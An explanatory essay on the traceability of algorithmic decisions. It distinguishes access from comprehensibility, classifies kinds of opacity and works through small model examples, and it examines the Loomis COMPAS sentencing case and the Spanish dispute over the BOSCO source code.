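# Tracing algorithmic decisions: access, comprehensibility and the black box problem

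## What it takes to trace a decision

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that takes an input and produces an output. Long division is one, and so is the rule a bank's computer uses to turn an applicant's income and debts into a credit score. An algorithmic decision is one that a program makes by such a procedure, or that a person makes using the program's output. Examples include refusing a loan, putting a name on a no-fly list and sending an email to the spam folder. Courts, hospitals, schools and local governments also rely on such decisions. Tracing a decision means reconstructing how it came about, from the input data, through the calculation, to the output and the people responsible for it. Traceability is the possibility of doing this.

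Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, grouped the ethical debate about algorithms into six concerns, including traceability. The sequel to that review, *The Ethics of Algorithms* by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, uses the same six concerns. Three are about knowledge (the evidence an algorithm yields may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided) and two are about ethics (unfair outcomes and transformative effects). Traceability belongs to both groups because assigning blame for an outcome requires finding the chain of events that led to it.

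The 2016 review also names two components of transparency, accessibility and comprehensibility. Accessibility means that a given person can obtain the code, data, model, settings and records behind a decision. Comprehensibility means that a given person can work out from these materials why the system produced its output. Either can exist without the other. A company can keep a simple formula secret, or it can publish a model file of a hundred billion numbers that its own engineers cannot interpret.

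A trace can show what caused a decision, but not whether the decision was right. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from a customer whose credit card application a system has rejected, and observes that a customer who asks "why?" wants a justification and not only a causal story. A trace may show that the applicant's postcode tipped the score. People would still have to argue over whether a postcode is a decent ground for refusing credit, but without the trace they would not know to question it.

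Opacity is a failure of access, comprehensibility or both, and it is always relative to someone. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Müller quotes, called a process opaque relative to a person at a time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. His definition leaves open why the person does not know them. A later definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek comes closer to identifying the two obstacles, because it says the person "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Taken literally, the "and" requires both failures, which is too strict, since an engineer who has every number in a model but can't understand any of them would not count as facing opacity.

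All this is popularly called the black box problem. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised the term "black box" in *The Black Box Society* (2015) for systems whose inputs and outputs we can observe, but "we cannot tell how one becomes the other" (quoted in Longo and Kudina, 2026, *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*). The term covers both systems that somebody keeps secret and systems that are open to inspection but that nobody can follow. Longo and Kudina find that it also covers other problems, including unpredictability and a lack of technical literacy.

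They also object to the black box metaphor. They argue that calls to open the box make a category mistake by assuming that whatever matters politically about an algorithm lies inside it. Published code may mean nothing to the public, while gig workers have worked out how to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. The Uber case is a fair example of understanding without access, but the drivers understand only a tendency. A driver who can predict when fares will rise still cannot show why a particular ride paid what it did, and a person who contests a decision has to deal with that particular decision.

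### Sorting the kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) sorts opacity into three forms by source, which Danaher's *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Intentional opacity is secrecy. Google, for example, does not want people to know exactly how its PageRank algorithm orders search results, partly because competitors would copy it and partly because people would manipulate their rankings. Illiterate opacity remains even when code is published, because most people cannot read it. Intrinsic opacity comes from the scale and character of machine learning. A model may draw on billions of examples with thousands of properties each, and the resulting rule is not one a human would write or can easily follow.

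The best reason to distinguish the three forms of opacity is that they call for different remedies. Legislators can address secrecy by requiring publication or, where full publication would do harm, by appointing auditors to examine the system, much as regulators examine new drugs. Schools can reduce technical illiteracy by teaching programming, and specialist journalists can explain the systems to everyone else. Danaher thought the only remedy for intrinsic opacity was to redesign the system, though he wrote before most of the current methods for explaining a model's output existed.

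Secrecy is a failure of access, and intrinsic opacity is a failure of comprehensibility that affects experts as well as lay people. Illiteracy is harder to classify. It is a failure of comprehensibility for someone on her own, but it disappears when she brings an engineer along, so its classification depends on whether one considers the person alone or with her advisers. It can also become a problem of access, because the engineer needs permission to look. Intrinsic opacity can create an access problem too. Danaher points out that large teams often cobble programs together from older code and connect them to other systems, and an analyst who wants to understand the whole must then collect the parts, perhaps from several owners.

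Burrell's list does not cover records that nobody kept. If a bank overwrites last year's model with this year's, the old model is lost, even though no one hid it or failed to understand it. This counts as a failure of access, but a court cannot fix it by ordering disclosure.

Müller sorts opacity into three kinds, according to who lacks knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how the system reached its output, but the bank or agency could find out and explain. Under standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, they cannot possibly know. Shallow opacity is mostly a problem of access, and standard opacity a problem of comprehensibility. Deep opacity, in Müller's examples, concerns whether a dataset is anonymous and what someone could derive from it, rather than how intricate a network is. An expert with the whole dataset and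 a perfect grasp of every current method still cannot answer these questions, because a future method or a merger with another dataset may reveal more. This is a serious obstacle for a patient deciding whether to consent to the use of her records, but it does not prevent tracing, which examines a calculation that has already taken place.

Müller is less consistent about the standard kind of opacity. In one passage, it limits what experts can know "even after research", but a little later he allows that an expert analyst can overcome some opacity that affects both users and programmers. The difference matters because studying the inside of a network would be pointless if research could never help.

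### The contents of a trace

Suppose a council gives a tax discount to people who live alone, and its program flags one woman's application for investigation. An outsider who wants to reconstruct how the program reached that decision needs the input data exactly as the program received it, because a clerk may have mistyped a house number that is correct on the paper form. The outsider also needs the code, including the steps that turn the form into numbers. If the program contains a model, the outsider also needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. They are usually stored in a separate file, and the same code can produce different decisions with different weights.

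Tracing a decision also requires the settings in force on the day, such as the model version and the cut-off. A score of 0.62 leads to a flag if the cut-off is 0.6, but not if it is 0.7. Logs record which version ran on which input, when, and with what result. A full trace includes what the official did, since the official may have followed the score, overruled it or never opened the file, and has to answer for the decision.

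Versions and settings need recording because systems keep changing after their release. Tsamados and colleagues note that this malleability lets developers repair an algorithm already in use, but also lets them blur the history of its development. Google, for example, revises its main search algorithm so often that the people it affects would have to monitor it constantly to keep their understanding up to date. The review discusses datasheets as a partial remedy. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a document giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. At the time of the review, there was no agreed format for documenting even the origin of a dataset.

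With all of this, the stranger can rerun the decision and should get the same output, provided that the program uses no randomness or the log has recorded it. A rerun is a strong check against a false account of the decision. It requires only access, because someone can repeat a calculation exactly without understanding why it produces its result. More disclosure does not always improve that understanding. Tsamados and colleagues cite work in which transparency overwhelmed users with information and so made the algorithm more opaque to them.

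### Training and weights

Programmers can write a decision rule line by line, or they can use machine learning, in which a procedure fits the rule to examples. This procedure produces a model, a function from inputs to outputs whose numerical parameters come from data. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) write in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that the designer has to find the right general family of functions and can leave the exact function to training.

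One of the smallest possible model families is output = w·x, which has a single weight w. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 0.2, and uses a past case in which x was 1 and the right answer was 1, so the model outputs 0.2. A loss function measures the error, here as the squared difference, (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2·(0.2 − 1)·1 = −1.6, so a higher w would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, training raises w by 0.1 × 1.6, from 0.2 to 0.36, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Further steps on the same case bring w closer to 1. A large network is trained the same way, with all its weights adjusted together on small batches of cases in random order, and a method called backpropagation computes the slope for each weight.

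The weight of 0.36 is the sum of a starting value and a correction, and nobody chose it for a reason that could be written down. In a large network, each weight is the sum of a great many corrections. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights if they start from different random values or process the cases in a different order. Why a model gave an output and why it has its weights are therefore separate questions. Answering the second for the model behind the council's flag would require the training data and a record of the training run, as well as the full trace of the flag.

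### A points score and a small network

A points score is the easiest kind of model to follow. Let x1 be 1 if a loan applicant has missed a payment in the past year and 0 otherwise, let x2 be 1 if the applicant already has another loan and 0 otherwise, and let the score be 3·x1 + 2·x2. Having another loan adds two points whatever the value of x1. The weight 2 is both part of the calculation and a reason a clerk could give the applicant. A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Machine learning can produce such models, so Müller goes too far when he attributes standard opacity to machine learning as a method.

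A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of what comes in, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result, very often max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The units between input and output make up the hidden layers. Here is a network with one hidden layer of two units:

score = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

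In the council example, x1 is 1 if the applicant states that she lives alone, and x2 is 1 if the population register lists one resident at her address.

| x1 | x2 | max(0, x1 + x2) | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 when x1 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x1 is 1. No single weight explains the score, and the reversal can't be seen from the four input weights, which all equal 1. The average effect of x2 over the two values of x1 is zero. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the register does not matter, although changing it flips the result every time. This is a persistent problem for feature attribution methods, which give each input one number for its share in the output.

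No points score can produce this pattern, which logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, describes it as the simplest function of yes-or-no inputs that a single-layer network cannot compute. Ma (2025) points out in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* that if the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should be flagged are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Algebra gives the same result. If the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and anything above a cut-off t is flagged, the scores for (1,0) and (0,1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the first two scores must both be above t and the other two must not, so the same sum would have to be both greater than 2t and not greater than 2t.

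The hidden layer gets around this by re-encoding the cases. One hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. *Breaking Through*, from the same course, describes this as a new coordinate system: (1,0) and (0,1) both map to (1,0), (0,0) stays where it is, and (1,1) maps to (2,1). A straight line can now separate the cases that score 1 from the others.

This network is still comprehensible. It flags an application when the applicant's statement and the register disagree, and a clerk could give the same reason. But that reason depends on both inputs together, and one finds it by working through the table. Other weights would also produce the same scores. For example, we can double everything inside the second unit and halve the weight in front of it, so that the formula ends in − max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2), without changing any score.

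### What size changes

The small network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights on the inputs, two constants in the hidden units, two weights on their outputs, and a final constant, which is zero here. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four cases, and a person can check them all. Ten inputs allow 1,024 cases and thirty allow over a billion, so a full table of cases is the first method to become impractical as inputs are added.

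Simplifying the network with algebra also becomes impractical as it grows. Each unit of the form max(0, z) outputs either zero or its sum z, and for any fixed pattern of zeros the whole network reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. In the example, two such sums cover everything between the four corners. The score is x1 + x2 when the inputs add up to 1 or less, and 2 − x1 − x2 when they add up to more. A layer of 100 units allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, although many of them may never occur. Anyone who has the weights can compute the sum for a particular input. In a network that classifies images, however, that sum has a term for every pixel, and it stops applying once a change in the picture switches a unit on or off.

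A network with millions or billions of weights still works by multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero, and a computer could print out every operation. But a reader can no longer expect a shorter description of them all, such as "the two records disagree". There may be one that nobody has found, or some networks may not have one.

Tracing requires accounting for one decision, not the whole model, so size alone does not fully explain why some models are hard to trace. A decision tree, which is a set of branching if-then questions, is far too big for anyone to take in if it has 100,000 endpoints. But if the tree is evenly balanced, any single decision passes through only about 17 questions, which a person can read in a minute. An ordinary neural network has no such short path, because a large share of its weights contributes to every output.

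Complexity is also sometimes deliberate. Tsamados and colleagues report Kirsten Martin's warning that the real difficulty of explaining such models should not become an incentive for organisations to build complex systems to shirk responsibility. An organisation could then use complexity instead of secrecy to hide its reasons.

### Placing a case

Access and comprehensibility give four combinations.

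| | The person could understand the material | The person could not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can obtain the material | A points score in a published regulation | A large neural network whose code and weights anyone may download |
| The person cannot obtain it | A points score that its owner keeps secret | A large neural network that runs only on its owner's computers |

How a case is classified depends on whose position one takes. A court's expert may have the file and understand it, while the defendant has neither the file nor the training to read it. The classification can also change over time, as disclosure improves access and a good adviser or a better method of explanation improves understanding. These changes are often partial, for instance when a company releases its code but withholds the weights.

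People in the bottom row also cannot find out whether they would understand the material, because the owner refuses to let them see it. They have only the owner's word even for whether it is a sum of four numbers or a network with a billion weights.

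## A secret risk score in a Wisconsin sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence report, which included the output of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a person will commit further crimes. After he was sentenced, Loomis argued that the use of a secret calculation had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

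COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe (later equivant) designed it to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview. The output lists needs, such as housing or treatment for substance abuse, and shows three bars on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The bars compare a person with a group that has a similar history and do not give the individual's chance of reoffending.

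The report also included a Department of Corrections warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

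### What Loomis and the judge could see

Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It contained a bar chart of his risk scores and a list of 21 questions with their answers, which included twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could therefore see many of the program's inputs, but Northpointe treated the rest as a trade secret and would not disclose the code or how the program weighs the answers and turns them into scores.

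David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court did not know whether the program compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis contended that the program counted it as a risk factor. The State replied that the program assessed men and women alike and then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. Anyone with the code could have found out which description was right, but the judges upheld the use of gender without knowing.

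Loomis relied on a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a plurality of the US Supreme Court had found that a judge denied a defendant due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin judges thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen everything the sentencing judge saw, could check the 21 answers, and could argue from other facts that the scores were wrong.

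This reply treats checking the inputs as if it were checking the score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later noticed a wrong entry on his form, but he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the entry had affected the score. Loomis would have faced the same difficulty with any mistake among his 21 answers.

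The claim failed on a narrower ground. The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That finding rests largely on the judge's own later account, though at sentencing he had named the assessment among his reasons. His account can't be tested by rerunning the decision without the score, as one could do with a program.

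The judge also explained that the score had reinforced what he already saw in Loomis's history. But the score draws largely on criminal history, as the Supreme Court noted, citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The judge was therefore, to a considerable extent, counting the same arrests twice, and he could not tell how much without knowing the score's weights.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. A judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

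The court further required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold the weights and the method of scoring.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
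- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

A judge learns from the first warning that the weights are secret, but not how much to discount the score. Suppose a defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme that the form does not cover. The judge cannot weigh the programme against the defendant's age and record without knowing how many points those contributed to the score.

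Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and had received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which declined in 2017 to hear the case, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The refusal left the state ruling in force but did not endorse it or set a precedent for other states.

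### Was the score hard to understand?

Northpointe's guide contains a formula for the violent reoffending score. Rudin and colleagues reproduce it, and with the weights numbered it reads:

violent score = −w1·(age) − w2·(age at first arrest) + w3·(history of violence) + w4·(vocational and educational problems) + w5·(history of noncompliance)

The guide does not give the weights. The last three terms are subscales that draw on 26 questionnaire items in total, and outsiders do not know how the items combine. Even so, this is a points score like the loan formula 3·x1 + 2·x2, with more inputs. COMPAS's owner kept the formula secret, but judging by the owner's description, it was simple enough for an expert with the weights to calculate Loomis's score by hand.

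If simple rules predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, a court has no need to accept a calculation that it cannot follow. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested this on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later arrests the news organisation ProPublica had published. They recruited 400 people online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, the descriptions contained seven facts: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and three totals for earlier adult and juvenile offences.

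The participants were right in 62 per cent of their judgments on average. Pooling about 20 judgments per defendant into one prediction raised accuracy to 67 per cent. COMPAS was 65.2 per cent accurate, a difference that Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes as statistically negligible. Dressel and Farid also fitted a linear model using only age and the total number of previous convictions, and found it nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

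Although the pooled participants and COMPAS were about equally accurate, they agreed on only 69.2 per cent of the defendants. They made opposite predictions for roughly 308 of the 1,000, and the accuracy figures imply that the participants were right about some 163 of these and COMPAS about some 145. An equally accurate substitute can show that a court could do without COMPAS, but it cannot explain why COMPAS gave a particular person a high score.

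In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had used, because most of the 137 items serve the needs assessment. This correction is fair, and it makes the secret formula look even simpler. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-input model on the same data. Such a model can overfit, which means that it fits chance patterns in its sample and looks more accurate than it is. But a linear model with two inputs has only three adjustable numbers, so it has little room to overfit what equivant itself called a large sample. The company also took the equal accuracy of the two models as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. COMPAS may predict well, but that is compatible with a published rule predicting just as well.

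A better objection is that the human participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and extended it to four datasets, with 645 participants. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with people 64 per cent accurate and COMPAS 65 per cent. For rearrest for violent crime, which happened to only 11 per cent of the defendants, COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate, people with feedback 83 per cent and people without it 60 per cent. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violent crime would have been about as accurate as COMPAS, but the participants without feedback badly overestimated the risk.

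So the comparison with lay people gives judges little reason to trust their own unaided predictions. The comparison between COMPAS and simple models holds up much better. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which uses a fixed curve to convert a weighted sum into a probability, to the same few facts participants saw. It reached 68 per cent accuracy in the first experiment and matched COMPAS in the second.

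### A rule list of three conditions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, went further and produced a rule that a judge could memorise. From the ProPublica data their algorithm, CORELS, found this list for predicting a new offence within two years:

1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict yes.
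3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS searches lists built from a fixed set of such conditions for the one that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for length. There are far too many lists to try one by one, so the algorithm computes, for each unfinished list, the lowest error that any extension of it could reach. If that is worse than the best complete list found so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to search, the best list is provably optimal for the training data and the set of conditions, though another kind of model might do better.

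In tests on cases held back from training, the researchers found accuracy close to that of COMPAS and equal to that of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, does not recommend this particular list for use in court, and the paper warns that such models only predict and do not identify causes. But a defendant can contest the list's calculation. If its priors correspond to the arrests in Loomis's file, his twelve arrests give a prediction of yes whatever his age. He could see that removing one mistaken arrest would not change the prediction, and that nine would have to be removed before the third rule stopped applying. A 40-year-old with four priors, one of them recorded by mistake, could see that the error had determined the prediction.

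### Reconstructing the age term

None of these substitutes recovers the COMPAS formula. Rudin and colleagues tried to recover one part of it, the effect of age, using the ProPublica data and probation records from the county clerk.

Their method starts from the published description, in which every input except the two ages can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. All 30-year-olds, for example, have the same contribution from age in their scores, and a bad record or a lack of work adds to it. The lowest score among them should therefore belong to someone with nothing to add, whose first arrest is the current one, so that age and age at first arrest are equal. In a plot of scores against age, the lower edge of the points shows the effect of age alone. Under the formula in the guide, this edge should be a straight line with slope −(w1 + w2).

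The edge turned out to be bent. For the general reoffending score, before its conversion to the one-to-ten scale, the researchers fitted three straight pieces:

| Age | Estimated contribution to the general score | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33.26 | −0.056·age − 0.179 | −0.56 |
| 33.26 to 50.02 | −0.032·age − 0.963 | −0.32 |
| 50.02 and over | −0.021·age − 1.541 | −0.21 |

The effect of age weakens more sharply in the violent score, where each additional year lowers the score by 0.205 before about age 22 but by only 0.025 after about age 48.

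This result depends on the data including, at most ages, at least one person with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If older defendants with clean records tended to score above the minimum on those items, the edge would flatten with age even under a straight-line formula. The two ages are also equal along the edge, so it shows only their combined effect, not how much each contributes.

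Northpointe's reply nearly settled the matter. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the company as calling the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and the transformation of variables beyond the guide's scope. They respond that it is odd to call an equation informal. On their reading, the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs, which would again make it a simple model.

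After subtracting the age term, the researchers had found only a weak link between the scores and criminal history, a strange result for a tool of this kind. In another correction, Northpointe pointed out that they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they counted arrests instead, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, which their wrong guess about this one input had obscured.

Reconstructing a formula from its outputs can refute a description of it, if the reconstruction's assumptions hold, but cannot establish the true formula. The small network that compared two records gave identical scores under different weights. When an outsider has only a sample of scores, even more formulas could fit, because formulas that agree on the sample may differ on other people. Reconstruction also cannot explain a puzzling individual score. Rudin and colleagues found a man with a history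 of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery whose score was 1, the lowest possible. They suspected a wrong or missing entry, but without the formula and his form they could not rule out a quirk of the calculation.

Secrecy also affected the public argument about race. ProPublica had reported that black defendants received higher scores after allowing for age and criminal history, but its statistical model assumed a straight-line effect of age. Black defendants in the Broward data are younger on average, so modelling age incorrectly can create an apparent effect of race. When Rudin's team removed their curved age term, adding race to the best of their models lowered its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but this too is a conjecture, because they had not seen the formula.

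### The case for secrecy

The argument for trade secrets is that they encourage investment. Northpointe spent years on sociological research, and a company has less reason to pay for such work if competitors can copy its product. Rudin and her colleagues grant this, but reply that academics build equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. This reply is convincing for predicting reoffending, but it would be weaker in a field where nobody had found a free substitute. A company can also protect its model with a patent, which grants exclusive rights in return for publication. Rudin and her colleagues report that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under one.

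The other usual argument for secrecy, besides security, which matters more in the Spanish case that follows, is that people who know the formula may game it, improving their score without becoming any less of a risk. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, limit "gaming" to socially undesirable behaviour that wins an unwarranted result, so a defendant who finds a job in order to lower his risk is not gaming. A defendant cannot game his age or his past arrests, but he can lie in the interview, for example when asked how hard he finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. He can guess which answer looks better without knowing its weight, so secret weights prevent only the more calculated lies.

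A stronger argument for secrecy is that a state can test a score without knowing its formula, by comparing the scores with what people did afterwards. New York ran such a study of COMPAS and found its accuracy satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not completed one when the court ruled. A tested secret score may well be better than a judge's intuition, which nobody can inspect either, and experiments by Lin and colleagues support this. This is a good argument for preferring a secret score to none, but published scores are also available.

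The law professors Cofone and Strandburg question whether courts should take pleas for secrecy at face value. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and may serve his own interests where the principal cannot observe him. Cofone and Strandburg regard those who build and use decision systems as agents of the public, in government and often in business. The plea for secrecy therefore comes from the party that the public needs to supervise, and it may be honest or may hide a careless or biased design.

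Cofone and Strandburg's test begins with errors, because a company can publish error rates without revealing its formula. If a system makes one type of error far more often than the other, or treats social groups very differently, the law should presume that more disclosure is required unless the decision-maker can justify the pattern. COMPAS would have met this condition. ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly classified as higher-risk, and that white defendants were more often wrongly classified as low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The Wisconsin judges knew of both positions and warned sentencing courts, whereas Cofone and Strandburg would have put the burden of explanation on those who made and used the score.

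A lopsided pattern does not prove misconduct. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. That model would trigger the same presumption, but its owner could answer it by publishing one line of arithmetic. The trigger also would not have helped Rodríguez if error rates across the population were good, because he had to show how one wrong entry affected his own score.

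Cofone and Strandburg address part of this difficulty by treating the people being assessed, the wider public and commercial competitors as separate audiences for disclosure. For COMPAS, the public could receive error rates and validation studies, and a defendant could learn how much each answer contributed to his score. An expert for the defence could examine the full formula under a court order that keeps it from competitors. Northpointe already made a similar distinction in its reply to Rudin's team, which stated that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. The person being scored did not have this access. If the statement also held for Wisconsin in 2016, the State had the answers that its own lawyer could not give the Supreme Court.

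## Spain's electricity-discount program and its withheld source code

Unlike the rule that scored Loomis, the rules for Spain's *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households, are public. They are in a statute, a royal decree and a ministerial order. The government withheld only the code of BOSCO, the program that applies them. BOSCO has no weights learned from past cases, so lack of access was the only obstacle to tracing its decisions. A competent programmer with the code could follow any of them line by line.

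A household applies to its electricity supplier, which types the applicant's details into BOSCO. The program checks them against records the supplier is not allowed to see, including tax and social security data. It then reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, or that it could not complete the check. The supplier must follow the result, and a refusal comes without reasons, according to *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the judgment by Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, that ended the dispute over the code.

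### A refusal worked through the rules

One way to qualify is to have a low income. The limit depends on the size of the household and can rise in special circumstances, such as a disability. Three groups qualify whatever their income: large families, people on the minimum retirement or permanent-incapacity pension, and recipients of the minimum living income, a state benefit. The ordinary discount is 35 per cent of the energy part of the bill, and households below a lower income limit get 50 per cent. Leaving out the formalities, the test for the ordinary discount is

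eligible = I or L or P or M

where I means that income is within the limit, L a large family, P a minimum pension of the right kind and M the minimum living income. One true condition is enough.

*The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a charity that campaigns for free software, retells a case that the research group AlgorithmWatch had described. A retired widow applied under the income test, and BOSCO rejected her automatically, although her status entitled her to the discount even with an income above the limit. FSFE counts both retirement and widowhood towards that status, but the judgment's summary of the rules mentions only retirement on the minimum pension. If she drew that pension, then I is false, P is true, and the formula makes her eligible.

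A program that stopped as soon as the income test failed, in effect computing eligible = I, would have refused her. A program that went on to the pension test but misread the type of pension in her record would also have refused her. An outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone which fault occurred, but a programmer could by reading the code.

Such a fault is easy to miss. The four conditions can be true or false in 16 combinations. The shortened formula gives the wrong answer in the seven where I is false and at least one other condition is true. It still gives the right answer for everyone with a low income, so a tester who tried only low-income households would not find the fault.

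Civio, a Madrid foundation that monitors public institutions, heard from several rejected applicants. In 2018 it had built an online calculator with the Spanish market regulator so that people could check whether they were entitled to the discount. Such a calculator translates the rules into code independently of BOSCO. If the two programs disagree about a household, at least one is wrong or they used different data, but the disagreement alone does not show which. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, the foundation discovered the errors through design documents it obtained from the ministry, not through the calculator.

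Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. The second complaint fits the ministerial order, under which suppliers run the check on large families only for the higher discount.

The number of people affected is unknown. FSFE reports that close to 1.5 million beneficiaries had been approved after a compulsory re-registration in 2018, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Faulty code could explain only part of that gap, since the gap also includes people who never applied. Civio had warned that nearly two million households would miss out unless the government explained and simplified the procedure.

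### From the request to the Tribunal Supremo

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code then in use and any other document showing how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. Civio then complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance.

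In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which the Council considered protected by intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists types of applicant and the result for each. These documents were enough to expose some errors but not to rule out others. For example, if the rule in the analysis is "at or below the limit" but a programmer has typed "below the limit", a household exactly on the limit loses its discount. Reading the analysis would not reveal the mistake, and the test cases would reveal it only if one of them covers a household exactly on the limit and someone has run it on the finished program.

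Civio went to court for the code and lost twice. In December 2021, the Central Administrative Court No. 8 in Madrid held that a public body makes the decision, using BOSCO as a tool, and that the decision's lawfulness depends on the published rules, not on the program. The court also held that the two documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, and it dismissed the alleged errors as unfounded. The National Court (Audiencia Nacional) upheld this ruling in April 2024. Civio had to pay 2,000 and 1,500 euros in legal costs for the two defeats. The Council changed its position on access to algorithms and withdrew as an opposing party when the case reached the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo).

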